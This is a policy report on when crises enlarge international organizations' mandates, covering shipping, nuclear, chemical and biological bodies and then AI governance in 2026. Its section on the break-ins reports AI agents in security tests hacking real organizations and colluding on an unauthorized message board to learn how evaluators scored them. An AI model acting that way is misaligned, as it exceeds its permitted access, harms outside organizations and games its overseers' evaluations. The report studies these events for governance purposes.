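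Nineteen states proposed an audit scheme in June 2002, according to the international body for sea charts (IHO, 2013). In 2003 the IMO Assembly endorsed a voluntary scheme similar to ICAO's, which had been compulsory since 1999, and asked for a design that would allow the audits to become mandatory later. The Assembly adopted the detailed rules in 2005, and voluntary audits ran from September 2006 to December 2015, according to IMO's *Historic background*.

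IMO's audits of member states became compulsory on 1 January 2016. IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme* explains that governments made them compulsory by amending SOLAS, the training convention and other treaties. ICAO had made its own audits compulsory through an Assembly resolution. Amending the treaties took longer, but it made the audits a treaty obligation, and tacit acceptance meant that IMO did not have to collect ratifications for each amendment.

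ICAO's example was probably more important to the scheme than any single disaster, because it showed that governments would let auditors in. The tanker Prestige broke up off Spain in November 2002 and badly polluted the coast, but the nineteen states had proposed the scheme five months earlier.

The IMO finished its first round of compulsory audits in July 2026, covering 168 members, or 94 percent (IMO (2026)). It aims to audit each member about every seven years, but this round took more than ten. The second round begins in July 2027 and will add continuous monitoring and prioritize higher-risk cases, much as ICAO's programmes do. The IMO depends on governments to nominate the auditors. It uses the findings mainly to direct technical help and does not penalize states with poor results.

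### The carbon price that governments put off

Tacit acceptance had also worked for climate rules. In July 2011 the parties to Annex VI adopted energy-efficiency standards for new ships by 49 votes to 5, despite opposition from China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others. Five states were far too few to block the standards by objecting, and the standards took effect in January 2013.

The Net-Zero Framework was a much larger step. It would set limits, tightening every year, on the greenhouse gases that ships over 5,000 gross tons emit per unit of energy they use. A ship that exceeded the limits would have to use credits from cleaner ships or pay into an IMO fund, initially at $100 or $380 per ton of excess emissions, depending on how far over it was. The fund would reward ships using very clean fuels and help developing countries. The IMO had never collected money from ships in this way.

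In April 2025 the environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions, according to ENGINE's *Qatar accedes to MARPOL Annex VI* (2026). The United States stayed away from that meeting but campaigned against the framework over the summer, and threatened its supporters with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions. An extraordinary session met in October to adopt the framework.

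At that session the United States asked the committee to switch to explicit acceptance. MARPOL lets the committee choose this when it adopts an amendment. American delegates argued that silence should not count as support for such a divisive measure. Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* quotes a later American paper calling tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* reports that most countries that spoke wanted to keep the usual procedure. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work".

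The American request was a way to block the framework, but it raised a fair question about whether tacit acceptance should apply to a charge that raises billions of dollars. Governments created the procedure so that technical rules could keep up with technology, and such a charge is closer to a tax, although the IMO rejects that word. Even under tacit acceptance, however, two-thirds of the voting parties would have had to adopt the framework openly, and any government could then have objected. The draft also contained fixed dates, and BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) warned that under explicit acceptance some requirements might have fallen due before the framework was in force. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, has an interest in predictable rules, but the warning seems correct.

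The committee never voted on the procedure. On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, according to Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. Adjournment needed only a simple majority, and all members could vote on it, not just the parties to Annex VI. The American fleet is too small to block an amendment under the tonnage test, so the United States had to win over other governments before the framework could be adopted. Tacit acceptance can overcome indifference only after a vote, so it cannot help a proposal that never reaches one.

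Opponents have since revived the objection that shipping states made in the 1950s. Several delegations argued in November 2026 that compulsory payments fall outside Annex VI, as Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports. The IMO's lawyers had already advised that the parties could include such payments. That advice is plausible because preventing pollution has been one of the organization's purposes since 1982, and a charge is one way to do it. But when governments made oil companies pay into the compensation fund in 1971, they used a separate treaty that each state could decline to ratify.

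The environment committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not reopen the adjourned session. Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, said members wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision could complicate putting the rules into practice later. His caution makes some sense, because the same governments would have to enforce the charge in their ports.

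The committee instead agreed on an outline for a new legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces the two sets of emissions targets with a single set that would later split in two, and that the outline gives no figures for either. Companies could also invest in clean shipping projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. The United States still wants a voluntary reward scheme. Tonga, which supports stronger rules, fears that the outline only postpones the main disputes.

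Talks resume in April 2027, with another important meeting that October, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). Under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would start to comply in 2030. If governments adopted a text in October 2027, it could enter into force by tacit acceptance in February 2029, after the minimum sixteen months, while explicit acceptance would set no date.

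## When crises leave organizations no stronger

Governments put off the shipping carbon price when there had been no recent disaster, but they have also refused organizations new powers in the months after one. They did not make safety inspections compulsory after the two worst accidents at nuclear power plants, or introduce inspections for biological weapons after the anthrax attacks of 2001.

### What changed after Chernobyl

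On 26 April 1986 a test at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine destroyed a reactor. The Soviet Union did not officially tell the IAEA for two days, and by then radiation had spread over much of Europe. In May the IAEA's Board called for two treaties, one requiring prompt warning of accidents that might affect other countries and one on emergency help. About 160 government experts drafted both in less than four weeks that summer. Members adopted them in September, and the first took effect on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

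The drafters could work so fast because the IAEA had already published voluntary guidelines on both subjects. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety*, the United States had pressed for a treaty on emergency response from 1981 to 1984, but other governments were content with guidelines. Many thought a treaty would intrude on their own safety regulation. They changed their minds after the Soviet Union failed to follow the guidelines.

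Neither treaty dealt with preventing accidents. IAEA experts had never inspected the Chernobyl reactor, and Austria, Finland and West Germany proposed compulsory safety standards, with inspectors to check compliance. The agency already ran Operational Safety Review Teams, whose experts spend about three weeks at a plant. But the teams went only where a government invited them, and their reports were confidential advice.

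In November 1986, more than 170 experts from 48 countries met and concluded that compulsory nuclear safety rules were unnecessary. The United States had strongly opposed such rules. Its ambassador to the IAEA called safety standards and inspections "jealously guarded national prerogatives", and American officials argued that a common standard would be set at the lowest level everyone could accept. They also expected inspections of 396 reactors of many designs to cost more than safeguards inspections did. Some countries without nuclear power worried that new programmes would take money from technical assistance.

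The practical objections were partly valid, since IAEA officials admitted that the agency would probably never be able to inspect every reactor. But they also thought an inspection programme would cost only a small fraction of what governments and companies spent on building and running reactors, so concerns about sovereignty seem to have mattered more than concerns about money.

National regulators kept their authority over safety. Plant operators set up their own body in 1989, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members review one another's plants and keep the reports confidential. By 1991 the IAEA had reviewed only 15 percent of the world's operating reactors, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1991). Three years later governments adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), a treaty on preventing accidents that commits them to general principles rather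 than detailed standards. Governments report to one another at regular meetings, and no inspector checks the reports on site.

Some analysts nevertheless count the response to Chernobyl as a success. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) write that the accident forced governments to accept binding conventions that Cold War tensions had blocked. The accident did produce law that most governments had not wanted two years earlier, and it gave states a new duty and the IAEA new tasks.

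But the agency gained no right to enter a reactor, and the duty to give warning covered only releases that could matter for another country's safety. France and Italy objected that the country where the accident happened would judge this for itself, which might allow the same delay again. The Cold War only partly explains the earlier resistance, since many governments wanted to keep control of safety regulation both before and after Chernobyl.

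### Fukushima and the word "voluntarily"

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and more than 160,000 people had to flee. In June, Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's Director General, told a conference of ministers that "business as usual" was impossible. At the conference, the IAEA recorded a suggestion to make its reviews of plants and regulators compulsory for every country with nuclear power and publish the results.

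The agency's plan weakened with each draft. Under an early version, its teams would have checked 10 percent of the world's reactors over three years, as Dahl reported in *UN atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks*. The agency then dropped the figure. According to Eco-Business' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened*, countries would "commit to periodically invite peer reviews" under one draft, but the next only "strongly encouraged" them to "voluntarily host" such reviews.

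The Board adopted the plan by consensus that September. Diplomats attributed the weaker text mostly to American pressure, according to Energy Daily's *Post Fukushima UN action plan approved*. Canada did not block the plan but told the Board that people would see it as "a timid response", according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Agency’s Board Adopts Safety Plan* (2011).

Switzerland then tried to change the law by proposing an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety in December 2013. It would have required countries to design and build plants to prevent accidents and avoid long-term contamination outside the site. Countries would also have had to apply these objectives to existing plants when they looked for safety improvements, which was the expensive part because it could mean refitting old reactors.

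Two-thirds of the voting parties agreed in 2014 to hold a conference on the amendment. A two-thirds majority could also have adopted it, according to elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*. But the participants chose to work by consensus (IAEA, *Summary Report*, 2015), which gave every opponent a veto. *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) cites diplomats who said the United States and Russia opposed the amendment. On 9 February 2015 the conference adopted the Vienna Declaration instead.

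The declaration repeats most of the Swiss ideas as a political commitment. Existing plants need only "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements, and governments must cover the subject in their national reports. American officials said that ratifying an amendment would have been slow and distracting. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador and the conference's president, warned against a "two tiered" system in which parties followed different rules. These concerns were reasonable, but they don't explain why governments that could accept a binding rule should not have gone ahead with one. The European Union had made a similar objective legally binding on its members in July 2014.

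Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, called the declaration a success in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. In an online statement quoted by Nasralla, he also said that the opposition had been mainly political and that many countries feared the cost of refitting. Opponents could point out that the American industry had already spent billions of dollars on safety since the accident. They were willing to pay for safer plants but did not want a treaty to set the required level of safety.

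The lessons people drew from Fukushima also weakened the case for a stronger IAEA. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion among the government, its regulators and the plant's operator. Foreign reviewers might have exposed such collusion, but a government could conclude that it only needed to make its own regulator more independent.

### When governments give the work to another body

After other crises, governments accepted new controls but did not put the existing organization in charge of them. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it described the explosion as peaceful. The test showed that exporters had sold sensitive technology on weak conditions.

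In 1975, the United States brought the main nuclear exporters together in London, and they formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, its members agreed to sell listed nuclear items only to buyers that accepted IAEA safeguards on them, and to be cautious about selling the technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The group has no founding treaty and no secretariat of its own.

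The exporters had good reasons to meet outside the IAEA. India and other buyers had seats on the agency's Board and would probably have resisted. A separate group could also include France, a major exporter that had not yet joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA gained inspection work from the guidelines but no authority over exports. In 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from one of its main conditions.

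The global financial crisis had a similar result. In April 2009 the G20 governments turned a loose forum of financial regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates rules for banks and markets. It publishes a list of banks whose failure could endanger the world's financial system, and these banks must hold more capital and accept closer supervision. The Board's decisions do not legally bind its members, so it depends on national regulators to carry them out.

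The IMF lacked the expertise and the legal power over banks that national regulators and central banks already had, and it had failed to give clear warning of the crash. It still gained compulsory financial assessments and far more money to lend, so the crisis divided the new work between two bodies. As Wilkinson and colleagues observe, poorer countries had little influence on the rules that followed. Countries that bought nuclear technology in the 1970s were in the same position. A small group can agree quickly in part because it leaves out governments that would object.

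### Anthrax and the treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but created no organization to check compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to fix this. The draft would have set up a new organization, required governments to declare relevant laboratories and factories, and allowed visits to those sites and investigations of suspected breaches. By July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had supported using the chairman's draft as the basis for a decision.

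On 25 July the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the draft would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (International Information Programs, *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, 2001). The other countries decided not to finish the protocol without the United States (Rissanen, *BWC AHG Struggles For A Way Forward*, 2001).

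Within months, someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. The convention's members met in Geneva that November, while investigators were still looking for the sender. On the last afternoon, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The proposal angered other delegations, according to the Acronym Institute, and the chairman suspended the meeting for a year.

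The attacks seem to have hardened the American position. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, notes that the United States already considered the protocol inadequate against terrorists and hostile states. The argument was partly sound. Inspectors can look for missing plutonium by weighing it, but this doesn't work for bacteria because someone can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent the letters, and occasional international visits would probably not have stopped one insider. But the visits might have made it harder for a government to run a large secret programme, which the protocol was mainly meant to prevent.

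The job of preventing biological attacks went mostly to national governments. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered them to pass laws against terrorists acquiring biological weapons. In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a support office with three staff. In December 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told members that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

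### How the chemical weapons inspectors gained a power

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). During Syria's civil war, OPCW teams investigated whether attackers had used chemical weapons, but not who the attackers were. In 2015 the UN Security Council gave the job of identifying them to a joint UN-OPCW team. The team held Syria's government responsible for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the team's mandate later that year.

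In March 2018, a nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and led a campaign to give the OPCW itself the power to identify attackers. In June, the OPCW's members adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, and it received 77 percent.

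Russia argued that only the Security Council, where it has a veto, could assign blame to a state. Other opponents said that the new task required an amendment to the convention. That requirement would have defeated the proposal, because a single vote against an amendment blocks it. The supporters relied instead on clauses that let the members decide any matter related to the convention and act to promote its purpose, as set out in OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018).

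The supporters' reading is defensible, since finding out who used a banned weapon is close to checking compliance. But the convention does not expressly give the inspectors this task, and a court might have found the question difficult.

The opponents also tried to block the budget. In October 2018 it won 27 votes in the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council, one short of the two-thirds it needed, but the full membership passed it the next month by 99 votes to 27. In April 2020 the new investigators concluded that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017, and a year later members suspended Syria's voting rights. They restored those rights in July 2026, after a new government replaced Bashar al-Assad's, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

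### How much an existing organization explains

The OPCW had trained investigators, access to laboratories and a governing body that could decide by vote, all of which the biological convention lacked. The convention's supporters were asking governments to negotiate, ratify and pay for a new organization, while Britain asked for one more task for the OPCW, which was already investigating the same attacks.

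However, other differences between the two cases mattered at least as much. The United States opposed the biological protocol but supported the OPCW proposal. It had a large biotechnology industry and military research laboratories that foreign visitors might have entered under the protocol, whereas naming the attackers in Syria had almost no drawbacks for it. If the United States had backed the protocol in 2001, the other countries would very likely have adopted it, even though no organization existed yet.

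Having an existing organization probably helped the proposal survive opposition. Russia firmly opposed it in 2018, but the OPCW's members could outvote Russia. The biological weapons talks ran by consensus, so one government could stop them. An existing organization isn't enough, though. The IAEA had expert review teams in both 1986 and 2011, and governments still refused to make the reviews compulsory.

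### Conditions for growth

These cases suggest five conditions that make it more likely that a crisis will enlarge an organization's mandate:

| Proposal | Powerful sponsor | Ready proposal | Existing institution | Blame on missing powers | Tolerable cost for possible blockers | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn of nuclear accidents, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
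| Compulsory nuclear safety inspections, 1986 | No | Only in outline | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Compulsory nuclear safety reviews, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Inspections for biological weapons, 2001 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Power to name chemical attackers, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for opponents without a veto | Yes |

A powerful sponsor can't succeed without support from other governments. The United States wanted sanctions against countries that sheltered hijackers in 1973, but too many governments feared the consequences for themselves. A ready proposal can also lose its appeal when the crisis comes, as the IMF's capital-account amendment did in 1997 and 1998.

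Whether a crisis strengthens an organization depends partly on what people blame for the failure. Russia's veto left the OPCW able to confirm a chemical attack but not to say who was responsible, so its supporters could point to a specific power it lacked. After the H1N1 pandemic, by contrast, critics blamed the WHO's own judgment, and the organization lost some of its freedom of action. The same event can be blamed on an organization's lack of power or on its poor judgment, and its supporters may have only a few weeks to argue for the first explanation.

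The last condition is probably the most important, because a government that can block a proposal doesn't need to win the argument. But five cases can't establish this firmly, and it is easier to judge which burdens were tolerable after seeing how governments voted. The conditions also overlap, since a state rarely sponsors a power that would heavily burden it.

Drafters can sometimes reduce what governments risk by supporting a proposal. The 2018 decision required the OPCW to identify attackers in Syria, whether or not Syria agreed. Everywhere else, the organization may help identify attackers only if the country where the attack happened asks, so most governments could vote for the new power without risking an investigation they had not requested.

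## International AI bodies after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of organizations that were not involved in testing the agents. Many governments treated the break-ins as a sign that existing arrangements had failed. But the international bodies that dealt with AI had almost no powers to expand, and states do not appear to have given them new ones by early December.

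### What the existing bodies may do

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and review existing research on AI's benefits, risks and effects. Their annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and campaigners. It ends with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The resolution limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI.

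In February 2026 the Assembly approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the Panel released a preliminary report there with evidence of human rights violations and growing harm to women and children. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced a Global Fund for AI, a network to help countries build expertise, and a child safety pledge. Hickok and colleagues, whose policy group had urged the UN to create such a panel, call the Panel and the Dialogue "concrete governance architecture", which is generous because neither body has authority over states or companies.

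The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government institutes that test AI models. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its present name a year later. China was not among the founders. The members run joint tests and compare methods, but the network has no founding treaty. Any access an institute has to a model before its release comes from national law or the institute's own arrangement with the developer.

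| Body | Subject matter | Duties on states | Access to information | Power to act without consent | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | None | Existing research, and whatever others volunteer | None | Outside experts, with support from UN staff |
| Global Dialogue | Governance of non-military AI | None | Whatever participants choose to share | None | Support from UN staff |
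| Measurement network | Methods for testing advanced models | None | Whatever member institutes share | None | Members' own institutes and budgets |

The IMO also began as an advisory body, but it soon had treaties to administer, which none of the three AI bodies has. The General Assembly could vote to give the Panel or the Dialogue new tasks, but that would not oblige a government or a company to open its records.

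### The break-ins

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored the test.

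*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to this error and partly to the models' behavior, concluding that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

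Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, September 2026). On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

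International bodies contributed little to these discoveries. Some of the evidence came from METR, a private non-profit, and much of the rest came from the companies themselves. The UN's Scientific Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face attack as the General Assembly opened in September, but the Panel had no right to see OpenAI's records or question its staff. Before ICAO introduced compulsory audits, it also depended on what governments chose to report. The Panel has even less direct access to the facts, because companies run the tests and a government may not know what happened in them.

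### The Security Council hears the company heads

The UK convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. France called another for 23 September 2026, when it held the Council's presidency. The Center on International Cooperation describes this as the first meeting to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them.

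France argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security. This argument could matter a great deal in law because the Council can bind every state at once, as it did on the financing of terrorism in 2001. No other body that discussed AI in 2026 has that power. But any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States, can veto a binding resolution.

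Several of the invited speakers wanted governments to share information about incidents. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, called for rapid reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states verify a model's capabilities.

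Companies have practical reasons to ask for international rules about their own products, since a company that has already published its incidents loses little from a rule that makes its competitors publish theirs.

The American government rejected a stronger international role. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he said worries about control were no reason to pause AI's development or constrain it with a new global structure. This position predated the break-ins. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign group, lists the view that no international body can impose centralized mandates on AI among earlier American positions at the UN.

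Other permanent members differed on who should make the rules:

- France wanted countries to write them together within the UN and create a global mechanism for governing AI, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report in Chinese.
- Russia said each state should decide on controls for itself, and that international talks should take place between governments and by consensus. Consensus would give every government a veto, as it did in the talks on biological weapons.
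- Britain plans to make AI central to the G20 when it takes over the presidency in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, wants a single set of global safety standards.
- China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated the following week in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). It had already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025.

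China's position may differ less from the American one in practice than it sounds. Supporting the UN as a forum demands little of China as long as no UN body can inspect its companies. The British plan avoids the Council's veto, and the G20 did create the Financial Stability Board in 2009. But the G20 also works by consensus, and the United States supported the 2009 reforms.

### A warning channel without published rules

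Two days after the Council meeting, the United States agreed with China to a small part of what it had opposed at the UN. President Trump had been hosting President Xi Jinping in Washington, and late on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

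Hours earlier, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had written in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. That description still seems fair, since the announcement was only a few sentences in each government's account of the visit. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other.

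Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. As of 17 November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier warning systems had clearer rules:

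| Arrangement | What triggers a warning | Who handles it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release that could matter for another country's safety | National contact points and the IAEA | Immediately |
| International Health Regulations, 2005 | An event that may be an international emergency, judged by four questions | National contact points and the WHO | 24 hours after the assessment |
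| US–China AI channel, 2026 | "Serious" incidents, with no published definition | Not announced | "Prompt", with no published time limit |

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The 1963 hotline agreement also did not list events that would require its use, although it did specify the equipment and the cable route. The two governments did not promise to warn each other about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion until 1971. A loose arrangement can therefore acquire duties later, but in that case it took eight years and a separate agreement. The channel also covers only two countries, and nothing announced so far would require a warning to Australia if an American AI agent entered Australian systems.

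China and the United States held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September and scheduled the next for November, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

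After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue or any progress on the channel. The understanding may be important, but it concerns how armed forces use AI, whereas the summer's break-ins happened during companies' tests. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

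### What Guterres and smaller states asked for

At the General Assembly in September, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. At its close, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI's risks within a year and to establish independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so countries could learn from one another.

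A Secretary-General can ask for negotiations but cannot make governments hold them. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Reaching agreement within a year would be fast. Governments wrote the 1986 nuclear accident treaties in less time, but they started from existing guidelines, and the Additional Protocol took six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Incident reporting may be the part of the framework closest to agreement, since Bengio, Altman and Guterres all asked for some form of it.

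Smaller states wanted different things from the summit. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Finland's minister said the summit had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, reported that participants supported an international initiative to keep such models under human control, but she also said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries a basic level of computing power, and the summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI in the Global South.

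Poorer countries may judge an AI framework partly by whether it gives them access to the technology, since developing countries had similar priorities when the IAEA's members negotiated the Additional Protocol. Access would also give them a reason to support oversight, though companies and richer governments would have to pay for much of that access.

### Whether any mandate has changed

States have so far held discussions and promised notification, but no public decision since July has given the Panel, the Dialogue or the measurement network a new power or a right to information. The Panel produced its brief on the Hugging Face attack quickly, under its existing mandate. The US–China channel may produce useful warnings, but it is an arrangement between two governments and does not expand any organization's mandate.

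On 21 November, governments agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The talks had been going on for 13 years, so the summer's break-ins were not a major cause of the agreement.

Five months is too short a time to conclude that the incidents will change nothing. ICAO took 14 months after 9/11 to start its security audits, even though it already had staff and a tested method. The AI bodies have no inspectors and no agreed definition of an incident.

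American opposition is a larger obstacle than the lack of time. The companies in the best-documented cases are American, so an international inspector would need access that only they or their government could provide. People can also blame the break-ins on careless testing or weak national rules, and neither explanation implies that international bodies need new powers. American positions can change quickly, as the one on IMF assessments did in 2008. But the break-ins had not produced a similar change by 19 November 2026, when Trump again opposed global regulation of AI in front of the other Asia-Pacific leaders (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

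## How a narrow AI body could be built to grow

American opposition makes a strong international AI agency very unlikely for now, so some researchers want governments to start with a modest one and expand it later. This idea has some precedent, since ICAO, the IAEA and the IMO all started with weak powers. But it requires governments to take several steps in turn, and in the past they have often failed to take at least one.

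### Four premises

The case for starting small rests on four premises:

1. Enough states will accept a small body now.
2. A crisis will later make governments want a stronger one.
3. Governments will give the new powers to the body that already exists.
4. The new powers will arrive in time to prevent serious harm.

Suppose each premise has a 70 percent chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. Nobody can estimate these odds reliably, but the arithmetic shows how an argument can be weak even if every step sounds likely. A small body that never grew might still be worth having, for instance because it passed on warnings.

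The early history of nuclear power supports the claim that states will accept a small body. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international organization control of all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, some of which attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty and a Soviet belief that the plan would preserve American dominance. Governments did accept the much weaker IAEA in 1957. In 2025 they also accepted a UN panel on AI, but it can only study and advise, so it is weaker evidence that they would accept an AI body with even a modest right to information.

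It is harder to predict whether a crisis would create demand for a broader mandate. Governments refused compulsory nuclear safety inspections after both Chernobyl and Fukushima. Wilkinson and colleagues expect reform mainly after crises that have a clear cause and hurt all the major powers alike. They treat COVID-19 as the pattern to avoid, because governments disputed its origin and could blame one another. An AI incident could easily lead to similar disputes and blame if one company's model harmed people in another country.

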